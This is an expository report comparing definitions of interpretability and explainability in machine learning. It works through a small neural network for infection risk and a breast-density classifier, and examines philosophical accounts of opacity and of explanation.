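# Interpretability and explainability in machine learning: the difference between them and its use in science and medicine

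## What a black box model is and why people ask for its reasons

In machine learning, people supply examples of a task, and a training procedure adjusts a computer program until its outputs fit those examples well, so nobody has to write out the rules. The resulting program, called a model, might estimate a patient's risk of infection or sort the particle collisions in a physics experiment. Some models are short enough to read, but many are what engineers call black boxes, meaning that people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

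In discussions of black box models, interpretability is how far people can follow a model's workings, while explainability is whether anyone can say why it produces its outputs, even without following its workings. Many writers treat the words as synonyms, and those who separate them do not all define the difference in the same way. The difference has practical consequences in medicine, where people act on a model's outputs, and in science, where they hope to learn from them.

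### How a neural network turns numbers into an output

Much of the debate concerns neural networks, which consist of nodes arranged in layers. Each node takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function.

In an invented example, a network scores the risk of infection from two inputs, temperature and pulse. The temperature input is the number of degrees above 37 °C, and the pulse input is the number of beats per minute above 80, divided by 10, so a patient at 39 °C with a pulse of 110 has inputs of 2 and 3. Node A multiplies both inputs by 1, adds them and subtracts 3, which gives 2. Node B multiplies temperature by −1 and pulse by 1, then adds them, which gives 1. (Both nodes replace any negative result with zero.) The output node multiplies A's value by 2 and B's by −1, adds them and subtracts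 1, which gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. Finally, the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts this sum z to a number between 0 and 1, which gives the patient a score of 0.88.

| Temperature | Pulse | Node A | Node B | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 °C | 110 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 39 °C | 120 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 37 °C | 100 | 0 | 2 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 37 °C | 110 | 0 | 3 | −4 | 0.02 |

A pulse ten beats faster raises the score of the patient with a fever but lowers the score of the patient without one. The network has only nine numbers (six weights and three constants), so a reader can see why. Node A stays at zero until fever and pulse together pass a threshold, then raises the score. Node B grows as the pulse rises relative to the fever, and it lowers the score. A reader might suppose that a fast pulse without fever has some other cause, such as exertion, but that is the reader's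 own interpretation, since no number in the network represents exertion.

In a real network, training sets the weights. Suppose hospital records show that the first patient had an infection, so the right answer was 1 and the score was 0.12 too low. A common training rule changes each weight leading into the output node by a small fraction of the error, say a tenth, times the value that the weight multiplied. The weight on node A goes from 2 to about 2.02, and the weight on node B from −1 to about −0.99. A similar calculation, working backwards from the output, adjusts the earlier layer, and the procedure then moves on to the next patient. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that developers choose the network's general design, the learning procedure and the data, but typically not the weights, so they do not fully determine how the network solves the problem.

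Networks used in practice do the same arithmetic on a much larger scale. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) describes a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. It has 18 layers and was trained on 41,479 images. Its classifications matched expert assessments 77% of the time in testing and 90% in clinical use. Networks of this standard design have around eleven million weights. Reading them at one per second, without sleeping, would take a person about four months.

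Patiently following every calculation would not solve the problem, however. In the small network, the effect of a faster pulse depended on whether node A was above zero. Two such nodes have four possible combinations of on and off, and thirty have more than a billion. Not every combination need occur, but each one that does can change what an input contributes. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, grants that an observer of a smaller network could trace every node's response to a new image and so predict the classification. The observer would still not know why the network classified the image successfully, or how much each node contributed. Zednik adds that what a network has learned often does not correspond neatly to individual weights, so a complete list of weights may be the wrong place to look for it.

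### Complexity, secrecy and the limits of the user

Philosophers call this resistance to being known opacity. In an influential definition from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and too complex for any group of people to reproduce, but the definition also applies to neural networks. Unlike complexity, opacity in this sense depends on who is trying to know the process as well as on the process itself.

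Beisbart (2021) argues in *Opacity thought through* that Humphreys leaves unclear which elements are relevant. A scientist may well know all the steps of a simulation if we divide it into a few large ones, but if we divide it into single additions, it is doubtful that every one matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems to fit machine learning better. An engineer with access to all the weights of the mammogram network can look up any step of the computation and may still have no idea why the network labelled a particular image "dense".

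Systems that don't use machine learning can also be opaque. Creel discusses climate models to which programmers have added patches over the years just to make the model work, with no other theoretical motive. Although people wrote every line, it can be hard for anyone to say what procedure the whole model now follows. Creel therefore distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a person might lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the overall rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with one machine and one set of data. A person can have one kind without another. For example, cosmic rays sometimes flip stored bits in balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the algorithm would not reveal that error.

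A model can also be opaque because a company or government keeps its workings secret. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell listed such secrecy as a source of opacity, along with technical illiteracy and scale and complexity. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) takes up her analysis and gives the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. COMPAS is proprietary, but its documentation indicates that the model is not too complex to follow.

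Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, has released two proprietary models that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2018 version is a penalized logistic regression, which is essentially one weighted sum passed through the logistic function, much like the output node above. The 2022 version combines many small decision trees. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the newer model, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the older one. If the company published the older model's weights, a hospital statistician could recompute any score and see which terms produced it. If it published the newer model, the model would no longer be secret, but much of its complexity would remain.

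Some opacity exists only for certain people. Zednik illustrates this with a program that scores loan applicants. A bank teller who does not know whether to enter the year or the day of birth first cannot operate the program properly. The employee who decides on the loan may not know that an output of 0.794 signals high risk. A regulator may be unable to tell whether the program associates a foreign birthplace with default. A list of the program's weights would not help any of them much, and a line of instructions would solve the teller's problem. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) notes that some philosophers therefore prefer to speak of black box problems in the plural.

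### Explanandum, explanans and post-hoc explanation

Every explanation has something that needs explaining, called the explanandum, and statements that explain it, called the explanans. Erasmus and colleagues add a process that connects the two. In one of their examples, a steel bearing moves across a flat table. The movement is the explanandum. The explanans is a law (magnetic fields attract ferrous metals) and a fact (someone has brought a magnet close). The connecting process is deduction, because the movement follows from the law and the fact together.

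The small network fits the same pattern. Its score of 0.88 is the explanandum, and the weights, the inputs and the rules of arithmetic are the explanans. Together these explain why the network gave this patient a high score, but however accurate the score is, they do not explain why the patient has an infection, which depends on bacteria and the body. It is important to keep the explanandum fixed because similar questions like these can have very different answers.

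People who cannot follow a model can still ask for a post-hoc explanation, an account of its outputs produced after training without changing the model. The simplest way to get one is to vary an input and watch the output. Someone who knew nothing of nodes A and B could raise the feverish patient's pulse from 110 to 120, see the score rise from 0.88 to 0.95, and report that a fast pulse counts towards infection. The report would be correct for that patient but wrong for the patient at 37 °C. Researchers have developed far more careful techniques, but there is still a risk that an explanation that is true for one case does not hold for the model as a whole. An alternative that avoids this problem is to build a model simple enough to read.

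### Who asks for reasons, and what they want

A doctor who receives an alert from a model has to decide whether to act on it. In a study of 227,091 hospital encounters, Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold so that Epic's newer sepsis model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, depending on the health system. A reason attached to the alert might help a doctor tell the true alarms from the false ones.

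In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care units. The participants valued explanations most when a case was complex or unfamiliar, and thought they mattered less as users gained experience with a tool. They were not greatly troubled when two methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was accurate. The scenarios contained only accurate alerts, so the interviews provide little evidence about how an explanation might help someone catch an inaccurate alert.

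In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, nine of 20 clinicians said they would have more confidence in a recommendation that came with a rationale, especially if the suggestion was unfamiliar. One of them, considering an antidepressant for a patient on aspirin, wanted to see the risk of bleeding weighed against the cardiovascular risk of the alternative. These risks are facts about drugs and patients, and Zednik argues more generally that many people who ask why a system does what it does need to look at the world the data describe rather than inside the system.

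A patient may be owed a justification for a decision, not only an account of what caused it. An applicant who learns that a loan was refused because of low income can still ask whether income was a fair basis for refusing it. European data protection law may give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, although lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much it guarantees. In the interviews behind *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care*, some patients asked for a brief account of how the system reaches its decisions, while others were content to rely on their physicians and on regulation. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a patient needs to hear in plain language what a result means, how certain it is and whether it changes the options. An endoscopist in the same case may want to know where the lesion is.

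Developers ask for a model's reasons so that they can find faults. In a well-known story, which Zednik considers probably apocryphal, a network was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The friendly tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the enemy tanks on cloudy ones, so the network learned to distinguish the weather instead. A developer needs to find out what the network responds to, and then which parts to change. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) allows explanations for engineers to describe a system's inner workings in technical language that would be of no use to a patient. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021), a case study of a system for classifying COVID-19 patients for intensive care, found distinct needs within a single project, among the development team, medical experts, decision makers and the wider audience.

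Scientists often also want a hypothesis about nature. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors register 600 million particle collisions per second and software discards all but about 100 of them. Some of the physicists objected to using neural networks for this selection, partly because they could no longer check why an event had been discarded, and partly because a classifier that sorts events correctly may still offer little insight into new physics.

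Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish the reliability of an opaque method without opening it, provided that other methods supply independent checks on its results. By contrast, *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* quotes a definition of the black box problem in which people cannot understand the reasons for a decision "because the system itself is not understandable". This definition presupposes that people must understand the system to understand its reasons. It is an open question whether doctors, patients, developers and scientists can get what they ask for by following a model's workings, from an account of its outputs, or from neither.

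## What the two words have been taken to mean

Doctors, patients, developers and scientists who want to know more about a model usually ask for one that is interpretable or explainable. Two of the most careful attempts to distinguish these words nearly swap their definitions. The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same cases.

Four invented systems can serve as examples. A hospital scores the risk of infection with five yes-or-no inputs: temperature above 38 °C, pulse above 100, fast breathing, recent surgery and age over 70. Each "yes" adds a point, and three or more points count as high risk. Another hospital buys the same score from a company that has renamed the inputs v1 to v5 and fills them in automatically. Its doctors can see that v1, v2 and v5 each added a point, but not what those inputs stand for. A radiology department uses a neural network that sorts mammograms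 into dense and not dense, and each result comes with a heat map that highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. A second department uses the same network without the heat map.

### One property with two names

Many researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable, treat the words as synonyms. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "interpretability or explainability" for how well a person could understand a system's decisions in a given context, and reserves "explanation" for explicitly explaining a decision to someone. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also writes "interpretability (or explainability)". A more recent survey, Mumuni and Mumuni's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2025), distinguishes the two. In an interpretable model, people can understand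 the prediction mechanism from its internal architecture, while an explainable model, or a stand-in for it, gives explicit descriptions of what informs its decisions, such as logical rules. The survey still uses the terms interchangeably, citing common practice.

If there is only one property, the score with named inputs has plenty of it and the network without a heat map has very little. The v1–v5 score is harder to place. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) quotes Miller's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision", and another based on whether a person can consistently predict the model's result. Anyone can predict the result of the v1–v5 score every time by counting the inputs that are present. But a doctor who is told that v1, v2 and v5 were present learns little about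 the cause of the decision. Even people who agree that the two words are synonyms could therefore disagree about whether they apply to this score.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that "interpretability" covered several different ideas. Many researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, which Lipton said gave their claims a "quasi-scientific character". Lipton sorted the ideas into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Transparency can apply at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example,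 that it will always settle on a single solution.

The v1–v5 score is simulatable but not decomposable, since Lipton holds that a model with anonymous inputs cannot be decomposable. The network with the heat map has some post-hoc interpretability but no transparency. Transparency depends on a model's size as well as its type, so a linear model with a huge number of inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even when the inputs have meaningful names, a weight may not mean what it appears to mean. In Lipton's example, a model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

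People can explain their decisions in words, although nobody can follow the workings of their brains. Human decision-making is therefore interpretable if the word means that decisions can be explained afterwards (post-hoc interpretability), but not if it means that the process itself can be followed (transparency). This makes it difficult to settle on a single definition of interpretability.

### A readable model or an account added afterwards

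One way to deal with Lipton's complaint is to give each side of this division its own word, roughly as Rudin (2018) does in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. An interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what people know about the domain, for instance that the risk never falls as a certain input rises. Explainable machine learning leaves the black box unchanged and adds a second model to explain it. Rudin wants people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions because such models provide their own explanations.

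The score with named inputs is interpretable in this sense. The v1–v5 score seems to be a borderline case. It has the short, additive form that Rudin often counts in a model's favor, but a doctor cannot compare it with medical knowledge without knowing what the inputs are. Rudin says that interpretability varies by domain and cannot have an all-purpose definition. The heat map makes the network explainable at most, and Rudin doubts even that. Such a map shows which part of an image affected the output but not how. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a picture of a dog. Rudin would rather call approximations of a black box "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations.

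Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They use "interpretation" for attempts to find out how a model really works, and "explanation" for attempts to make its decisions understandable to end users, often through an approximate second model. Like Zednik, they treat opacity as relative to the person, which would make the v1–v5 score a "glass box" for the company's engineers and a black box for the doctor. They offer their definitions of the two terms only as working definitions for their own paper. They report that usage in the field remains inconsistent, with some writers speaking of "interpretable explanations" and others of "explainable interpretations".

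Distinguishing the two words does not settle which property is better to have. *Towards Quantification of Explainability* ranks explainability above interpretability in importance, completeness and fidelity. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box can never have perfect fidelity, because an explanation that did could replace the original model. The two claims do not really conflict, since they concern different things called explainability, but a reader who missed this could easily think one refutes the other.

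### Structure, mechanism and meaning

Physicists usually worry more about whether anyone can connect a model with what scientists already know than about whether a second model is faithful. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability as the ability to understand, or approximate, a model's inner workings, and explainability as the ability to map that interpretation onto existing knowledge in the relevant field. On this account, explainability generally requires some interpretability first.

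Models outside machine learning illustrate the difference. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value, because interpretability concerns the form of the model. Astronomers use simple formulas fitted to simulations to describe how density varies within halos of dark matter, the invisible matter around galaxies. They know how each parameter changes the result but cannot explain why density varies in that particular way, so the formulas are interpretable but not fully explainable.

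Gambhir and colleagues say that interpretability does not depend on domain knowledge, so on their account the v1–v5 score is as interpretable as the score with named inputs. But nobody can explain it without finding out what the inputs are. Gambhir and colleagues treat heat maps (which they call saliency maps) as evidence about a model's structure, so the map makes the network slightly more interpretable. It would make the network more explainable only if a radiologist could connect the highlighted region with something known about breast tissue.

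*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the words almost the other way round. In this report, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation conveys what the output means to someone who has to make a decision. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's internal program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver needs to take the car to a mechanic.

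Broniatowski also imagines a system that puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 5% to 10% and advises a doctor not to prescribe antibiotics. An explanation would consist of the model's coefficients, the patient's symptoms, and how they combine to give that probability. An interpretation would be that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, that they could have uncomfortable side effects, and that unnecessary prescriptions could harm other people by promoting resistance. The distinction comes from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store information at several levels of precision at once, from exact figures to a rough gist, and prefer to make decisions using the least precise level that still distinguishes the options.

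By this definition, the output of the network without a heat map is interpretable, although nobody has explained it. A radiologist who knows that dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer can act on the label "dense" without knowing how the network arrived at it, just as the driver can act on the warning light. Most of the other definitions imply that this network is the least interpretable of the four cases. The definitions also classify the v1–v5 score's readable arithmetic differently, since Gambhir and colleagues would call it interpretability and Broniatowski would call it an explanation.

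### Starting from explanation or from understanding

Philosophers have tried to define the two words using older, better-studied concepts. Erasmus and colleagues start from explanation, and they count a full description of a network's weights and operations as an explanation of its output even if hardly anyone can understand it. By their definition, all four cases are explainable. They define interpretation as making an explanation more understandable, and interpretability as the ability to do this. In one of their examples, replacing an unknown variable, v, with "radiologically white tissue" makes an explanation clearer. The v1–v5 score needs the same treatment. A heat map is also an interpretation, because it replaces an unmanageable account of the whole network with a simpler account of one image.

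Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defines both words in terms of understanding. A model is interpretable for a stakeholder if and only if that person can understand it well enough. Fleisher defines "transparent" in the same way. A model is explainable to a stakeholder if and only if it comes with an XAI method whose output enables that person to understand why the system made its decision. On this account, people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation of it and can use the causal information in it. For example, a doctor who understands the named score could say that a patient with exactly three points would not have been flagged without the fever.

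If we take these definitions literally, the score with named inputs is interpretable but not explainable, because no XAI method comes with it. A doctor who can read the score does not need such a method, so calling a model explainable in Fleisher's sense is not always praise.

### The four cases compared

In the table below, the user is a doctor who does not know what v1 to v5 stand for. A few of the verdicts are the authors' own, such as Lipton's on anonymous inputs, but most are inferences from their definitions.

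| Usage | Score with named inputs | Score with v1 to v5 | Network with heat map | Network without heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller: one property | High | Doubtful | Low, but the map may help | Low |
| Lipton: several notions under one word | Transparent | Simulatable, not decomposable | Post-hoc interpretability only | None |
| Rudin: readable model or second model | Interpretable | Borderline interpretable | Explainable at most | Neither |
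| Erasmus and colleagues: interpretation of an explanation | Both | Both, if someone can name the inputs | Both, and the map is an interpretation | Both, but not yet interpreted |
| Gambhir and colleagues: structure or domain knowledge | Both | Interpretable only | Slightly interpretable | Barely interpretable |
| Broniatowski: meaning or mechanism | Both | Explainable, but only the result has meaning | Interpretable, partly explained | Interpretable only |
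| Fleisher: understanding by a stakeholder | Interpretable only | Probably neither | Explainable, if the map gives understanding | Neither |

The score with named inputs is the only case on which people largely agree. The disagreements over the other three are about definitions rather than facts. Two people could know every weight in the network and every pixel in the heat map and still differ over whether the network is interpretable. A hospital therefore learns very little from a company's statement that its model is interpretable unless the company also says which definition it is using.

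### The case for keeping the words apart

The most practical reason to separate the two words is that someone who asks for one thing may otherwise get the other. Suppose a hospital asks for an "explainable" system because it wants its statisticians to check how the system calculates each score. A company could add a heat map or a ranking of the inputs to its model and say it had met the requirement, even though the model would be just as hard to follow.

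The opposite happens in another of Broniatowski's examples, where an algorithm recommends rejecting someone who has applied to rent a home. The applicant could be given the model's equation and coefficients, which would let an expert reproduce the decision. But it would be more useful to tell the applicant that the problem was a lack of rental history, because they could then work on building one.

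Under US credit rules, a lender that refuses an application must disclose its principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A simplified account that an applicant finds helpful may not satisfy this rule if the model used different factors. Broniatowski argues that defining interpretability and explainability separately would let standards bodies set separate requirements for a system's technical design and its purpose, and eventually measure whether developers meet them.

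The distinction also matters in theory because it affects the common belief that people must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. Mumuni and Mumuni describe this both as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability and as one between accuracy and explainability, though they add that simple models compete well on simple problems. If the words mean different things, the trade-off may hold for only one of them. A post-hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot make the model less accurate. The network sorts every mammogram the same way whether or not anyone looks at a heat map. Any loss of accuracy must come from restricting the model's form so that people can follow it, and Rudin denies that this loss is usually significant when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful.

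Erasmus and colleagues also think that people have misdescribed the trade-off, but for a different reason. Greater complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but no less an explanation, so they conclude that any trade-off is between accuracy and understanding. Gambhir and colleagues split the trade-off into two. Interpretability trades off against expressivity, the range of functions a model can represent, and explainability trades off against adaptability, the range of data it can fit. At one extreme, a look-up table that stores every example can fit any data, but scientists can learn nothing general from it.

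The argument about accuracy is probably stronger than the one about requirements, though it may seem less urgent. A hospital can avoid the confusion over requirements by spelling out what it wants. But someone who believes that every explanation reduces accuracy may reject one that wouldn't have reduced it at all.

### Doubts about the distinction

The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks that the search for definitions is a distraction. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical feature captures them. It also argues that treating interpretability as the goal is a mistake, because people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve that. For instance, a hospital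 worried about whether the v1–v5 score was fair to women could compare the score's error rates for women and men without knowing what any of the inputs meant.

Pedeferri (2021), in a research summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, highlights Krishnan's point that explaining what caused an output does not justify it. If we ask a person why they gave an answer, we do not want to hear how their neurons were firing. Pedeferri also quotes Krishnan's concession that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

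Erasmus and colleagues find it plausible that there are other solutions, but reply that this is no reason to stop defining interpretability. Fleisher replies that basing all the terms on understanding removes the confusion, and says what people need to understand (why the system made its decision) and what they should be able to do as a result. This is only a partial answer, because someone still has to decide what counts as a "sufficient degree" of understanding, and that presumably depends on the aims that Krishnan wants to discuss directly. Krishnan's argument is less convincing when understanding is itself the aim, as it was for the physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who hoped for insight into new physics.

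Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, accepts the distinction but argues that the two are complements, because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. Leblanc defines interpretability, much as Rudin does, by how well a given person can understand a model's decision process from the model alone. Explainability refers to the methods that present hidden information about that process. Leblanc objects that researchers have seen the two as substitutes, so some explain black boxes while others build interpretable models and ignore the tools for explanation.

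An explanation of a black box is a simplification that users can check only against other simplifications. Reading a model has limits too. Leblanc cites Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different on a graph but produce almost the same regression line. Someone with only the line could understand it perfectly and still not know which dataset it came from. A readable model also doesn't show at a glance which training examples influenced it most, or what would have to change for a particular case to come out differently. Explanation methods can supply this information, and people can check it against the model if the model is readable. Leblanc also supports part of Krishnan's case, namely that knowing exactly how a model uses harmless-looking inputs is not enough to certify that it is fair, because those inputs may carry information about sensitive ones.

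### The senses used from here on

The rest of this report uses "interpretability" for following how a model works and "explainability" for accounting for its outputs, as it did at the outset. In these senses, a model can have both properties, as Leblanc recommends. A model's connection with domain knowledge is a separate matter, so the v1–v5 score is interpretable even though its user may learn nothing about the patient from it.

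In these senses, both scores are interpretable and explainable. The network is barely interpretable with or without its heat map, but the map gives at least a partial account of its outputs. Without the map, the network is explainable only if a complete list of its calculations, which no one could take in, counts as an account of why it produced a particular label.

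## The argument that a black box can be explained as it stands

Erasmus and colleagues hold that a complete list of a network's calculations does count as an account of why it produced a label, even if nobody could take the list in. If they are right, no neural network is too complex to explain, and many people who call for explainable medical AI already have what they are asking for. Their argument runs as follows:

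1. To explain an output is to connect it in the right way with an explanans, the statements that do the explaining.
2. Making the explanans more complex does not break that connection.
3. A network's weights, its input and the rule that turns its final numbers into a label have the right connection with its output.
4. The output is therefore explainable, whether or not anyone understands the explanation.

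They call the second premise the indefeasibility thesis, because it implies that complexity cannot defeat an explanation. In the earlier example of the steel bearing and the magnet, a physicist could add the distance between them and the friction of the table, and replace the law about magnets with several more detailed laws that together imply it. The new explanation would be harder to understand, and most people would like it less, but the movement would still follow from the premises.

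The thesis is about whether something counts as an explanation, not how good it is. On this view, an irrelevant addition makes an explanation worse but does not stop it from being one. Someone explaining why salt dissolved could add that salt under a magic spell also dissolves, and the explanation would still stand. It would fail only if it included something false, such as the claim that no other salt dissolves.

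Erasmus and colleagues reject an easier way to reach the same conclusion. Some philosophers think that explanations are the causes and mechanisms themselves, not descriptions of them. Every network would then automatically have an explanation. But people who call for explainable AI want explanations that a person can state, so the thesis has to apply to explanations that scientists could write down.

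### The breast-density classifier and four accounts of explanation

Philosophers disagree about what the right connection is, so Erasmus and colleagues test their premises against four well-known accounts, using the mammogram network described earlier. The network, a ResNet-18, has 17 layers that pick out patterns in the image and a final layer that combines the results to classify the image as fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense.

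The data consisted of 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. Those used for training were labelled with the density that a radiologist had originally recorded. According to *Mammographic Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning* (2019), which reports the original study, the developers then tested the network on 8,677 other mammograms (Erasmus and colleagues give 8,977). The network agreed with the recorded density 77% of the time when choosing among the four categories, and 87% of the time when judging only whether the tissue was dense. The developers also measured agreement using kappa, a statistic that is 0 if two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.67 on the test set and 0.78 against the consensus of five radiologists who read 500 of the same mammograms.

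In routine use at Massachusetts General Hospital, kappa rose to 0.85, and radiologists accepted the network's classification of dense or not dense in 10,149 of 10,763 cases (94%). The rise may be partly due to the procedure, since these radiologists saw the network's answer before accepting or rejecting it. In the Radiological Society of North America's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density*, the study's lead author, Constance Lehman, adds that the network was not necessarily wrong in the other 6% of cases, because radiologists judge density by eye and often differ. The network's "accuracy" therefore measures its agreement with radiologists.

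The oldest of the four accounts is the deductive-nomological one, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. It treats an explanation as a sound deductive argument that needs at least one law among its premises. A law has to be more than accidentally true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, contrast the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the statement that all members of a certain school board are bald, which might be true by coincidence. Erasmus and colleagues would explain why the network labelled a mammogram "dense" by listing the pixel values, the network's design, all its weights, and the rule that the image goes into the most probable category, from which the label can be calculated.

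Deduction alone is probably not enough for an explanation, though. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) cites a classic objection. Given the angle of the sun, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. The small infection network has the same problem. Given its weights, a pulse of 110 and a score of 0.88, one can deduce that the temperature is 39 °C, but the score does not explain the fever. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and suggest that it arises from neglecting causes.

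Hempel's inductive-statistical account covers events that laws make probable but not certain. For example, a mutation in the BRCA1 gene raises the probability of breast cancer and can help explain why a patient has it. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain why the network's labels are usually accurate, citing the training procedure and the training images. They use the deductive account to explain individual labels.

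The indefeasibility thesis is least secure for statistical explanations. A new fact can make the conclusion of a statistical argument less probable, whereas it cannot stop the conclusion of a deductive argument from following. Erasmus and colleagues say that the BRCA1 mutation could not explain a patient's cancer if it made cancer less likely, so it seems that new information could make a statistical explanation fail. They reply that the inference is still of the same kind, only less successful. A better reply might be that the explanation fails because of the new fact's content, not the complexity it adds.

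The other two accounts are about causes. In Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, an explanation places an event within a web of causal processes and their interactions. Noise cancellation, for instance, happens because a sound wave meets its inverse. Erasmus and colleagues count the operations of each layer in the classifier as processes and the signals between nodes as interactions.

New mechanists, such as Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, explain an event by describing the entities and activities that regularly bring it about, from initial conditions to a final state. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way. In the classifier, the entities are the nodes and layers, and the activities are the signals they send. The process starts with an image and ends with a category. Erasmus and colleagues see no need to describe the computer's circuits, because a mechanistic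 explanation can stop at whatever level the field treats as basic.

*Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* sets a higher standard, urging researchers to uncover the functional organisation of a trained system with strategies of discovery from the life sciences. A diagram of nodes and signals would not meet this standard, because it would look much the same for a ResNet-18 trained on a different task, such as sorting photographs of dogs. The two networks would differ in their weights, but a list of weights doesn't show what each part of a network is for.

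### What complexity costs

Erasmus and colleagues accept that networks become harder to understand as they grow, but they distinguish this from becoming harder to explain. In their view, understanding why something happened requires having an explanation of it and meeting a further condition, which depends partly on the person. Philosophers describe this condition differently. Henk de Regt, for example, thinks scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations.

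The small infection network passes de Regt's test for most readers. Once they know what nodes A and B do, they can tell, without calculating anything, that a fever will raise the score. Nobody can do this with the roughly eleven million weights of a ResNet-18. The explanation has the same form for both networks, but it lets a person anticipate the behaviour of only the small one.

This distinction is meant to remove a paradox about trust. Hard medical problems seem to need complex networks, and many people believe that complex networks are less explainable. If doctors also need an explanation to judge whether a system is trustworthy, then the more accurate a system is, the less able they are to judge it. That seems backwards, since accuracy should count in a system's favor. Erasmus and colleagues escape the paradox by denying that complex networks are less explainable. (Whether hard problems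 really need complex networks is a separate question.)

But the paradox returns if doctors need to understand an explanation before they can judge a system, and this is surely what many of them mean. An unreadable list of weights does not help a radiologist decide whether to overrule the label "dense". Erasmus and colleagues accept this and offer interpretation as the remedy. Their argument therefore helps developers identify the difficulty but does not reduce it.

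### Explanations that enlighten nobody

Some philosophers reject the distinction between explanation and understanding. Pragmatists about explanation, such as Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, believe that an explanation has to suit its audience and context. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) says that pragmatists recognise no explanation as ideal in every context. They could say that a patient who receives a model's eleven million weights has received no explanation.

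Erasmus and colleagues reply that scientists can choose the account of explanation that suits their purpose without making the audience part of the definition. They also argue that people can explain things they do not understand, and that this is a normal part of learning. A student may recite a correct explanation of the tides long before understanding it.

The example of the student does not quite settle the matter, because a teacher usually understands the explanation a student recites, whereas nobody understands the full calculation behind a ResNet-18's label. A closer comparison may be the computer-checked proof of the four-color theorem, which Erasmus and colleagues mention as a deduction that might be too long to hold in mind. Mathematicians accept such proofs, but a proof can show that a theorem is true without giving anyone a sense of why, and pragmatists would say the same of the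 weights.

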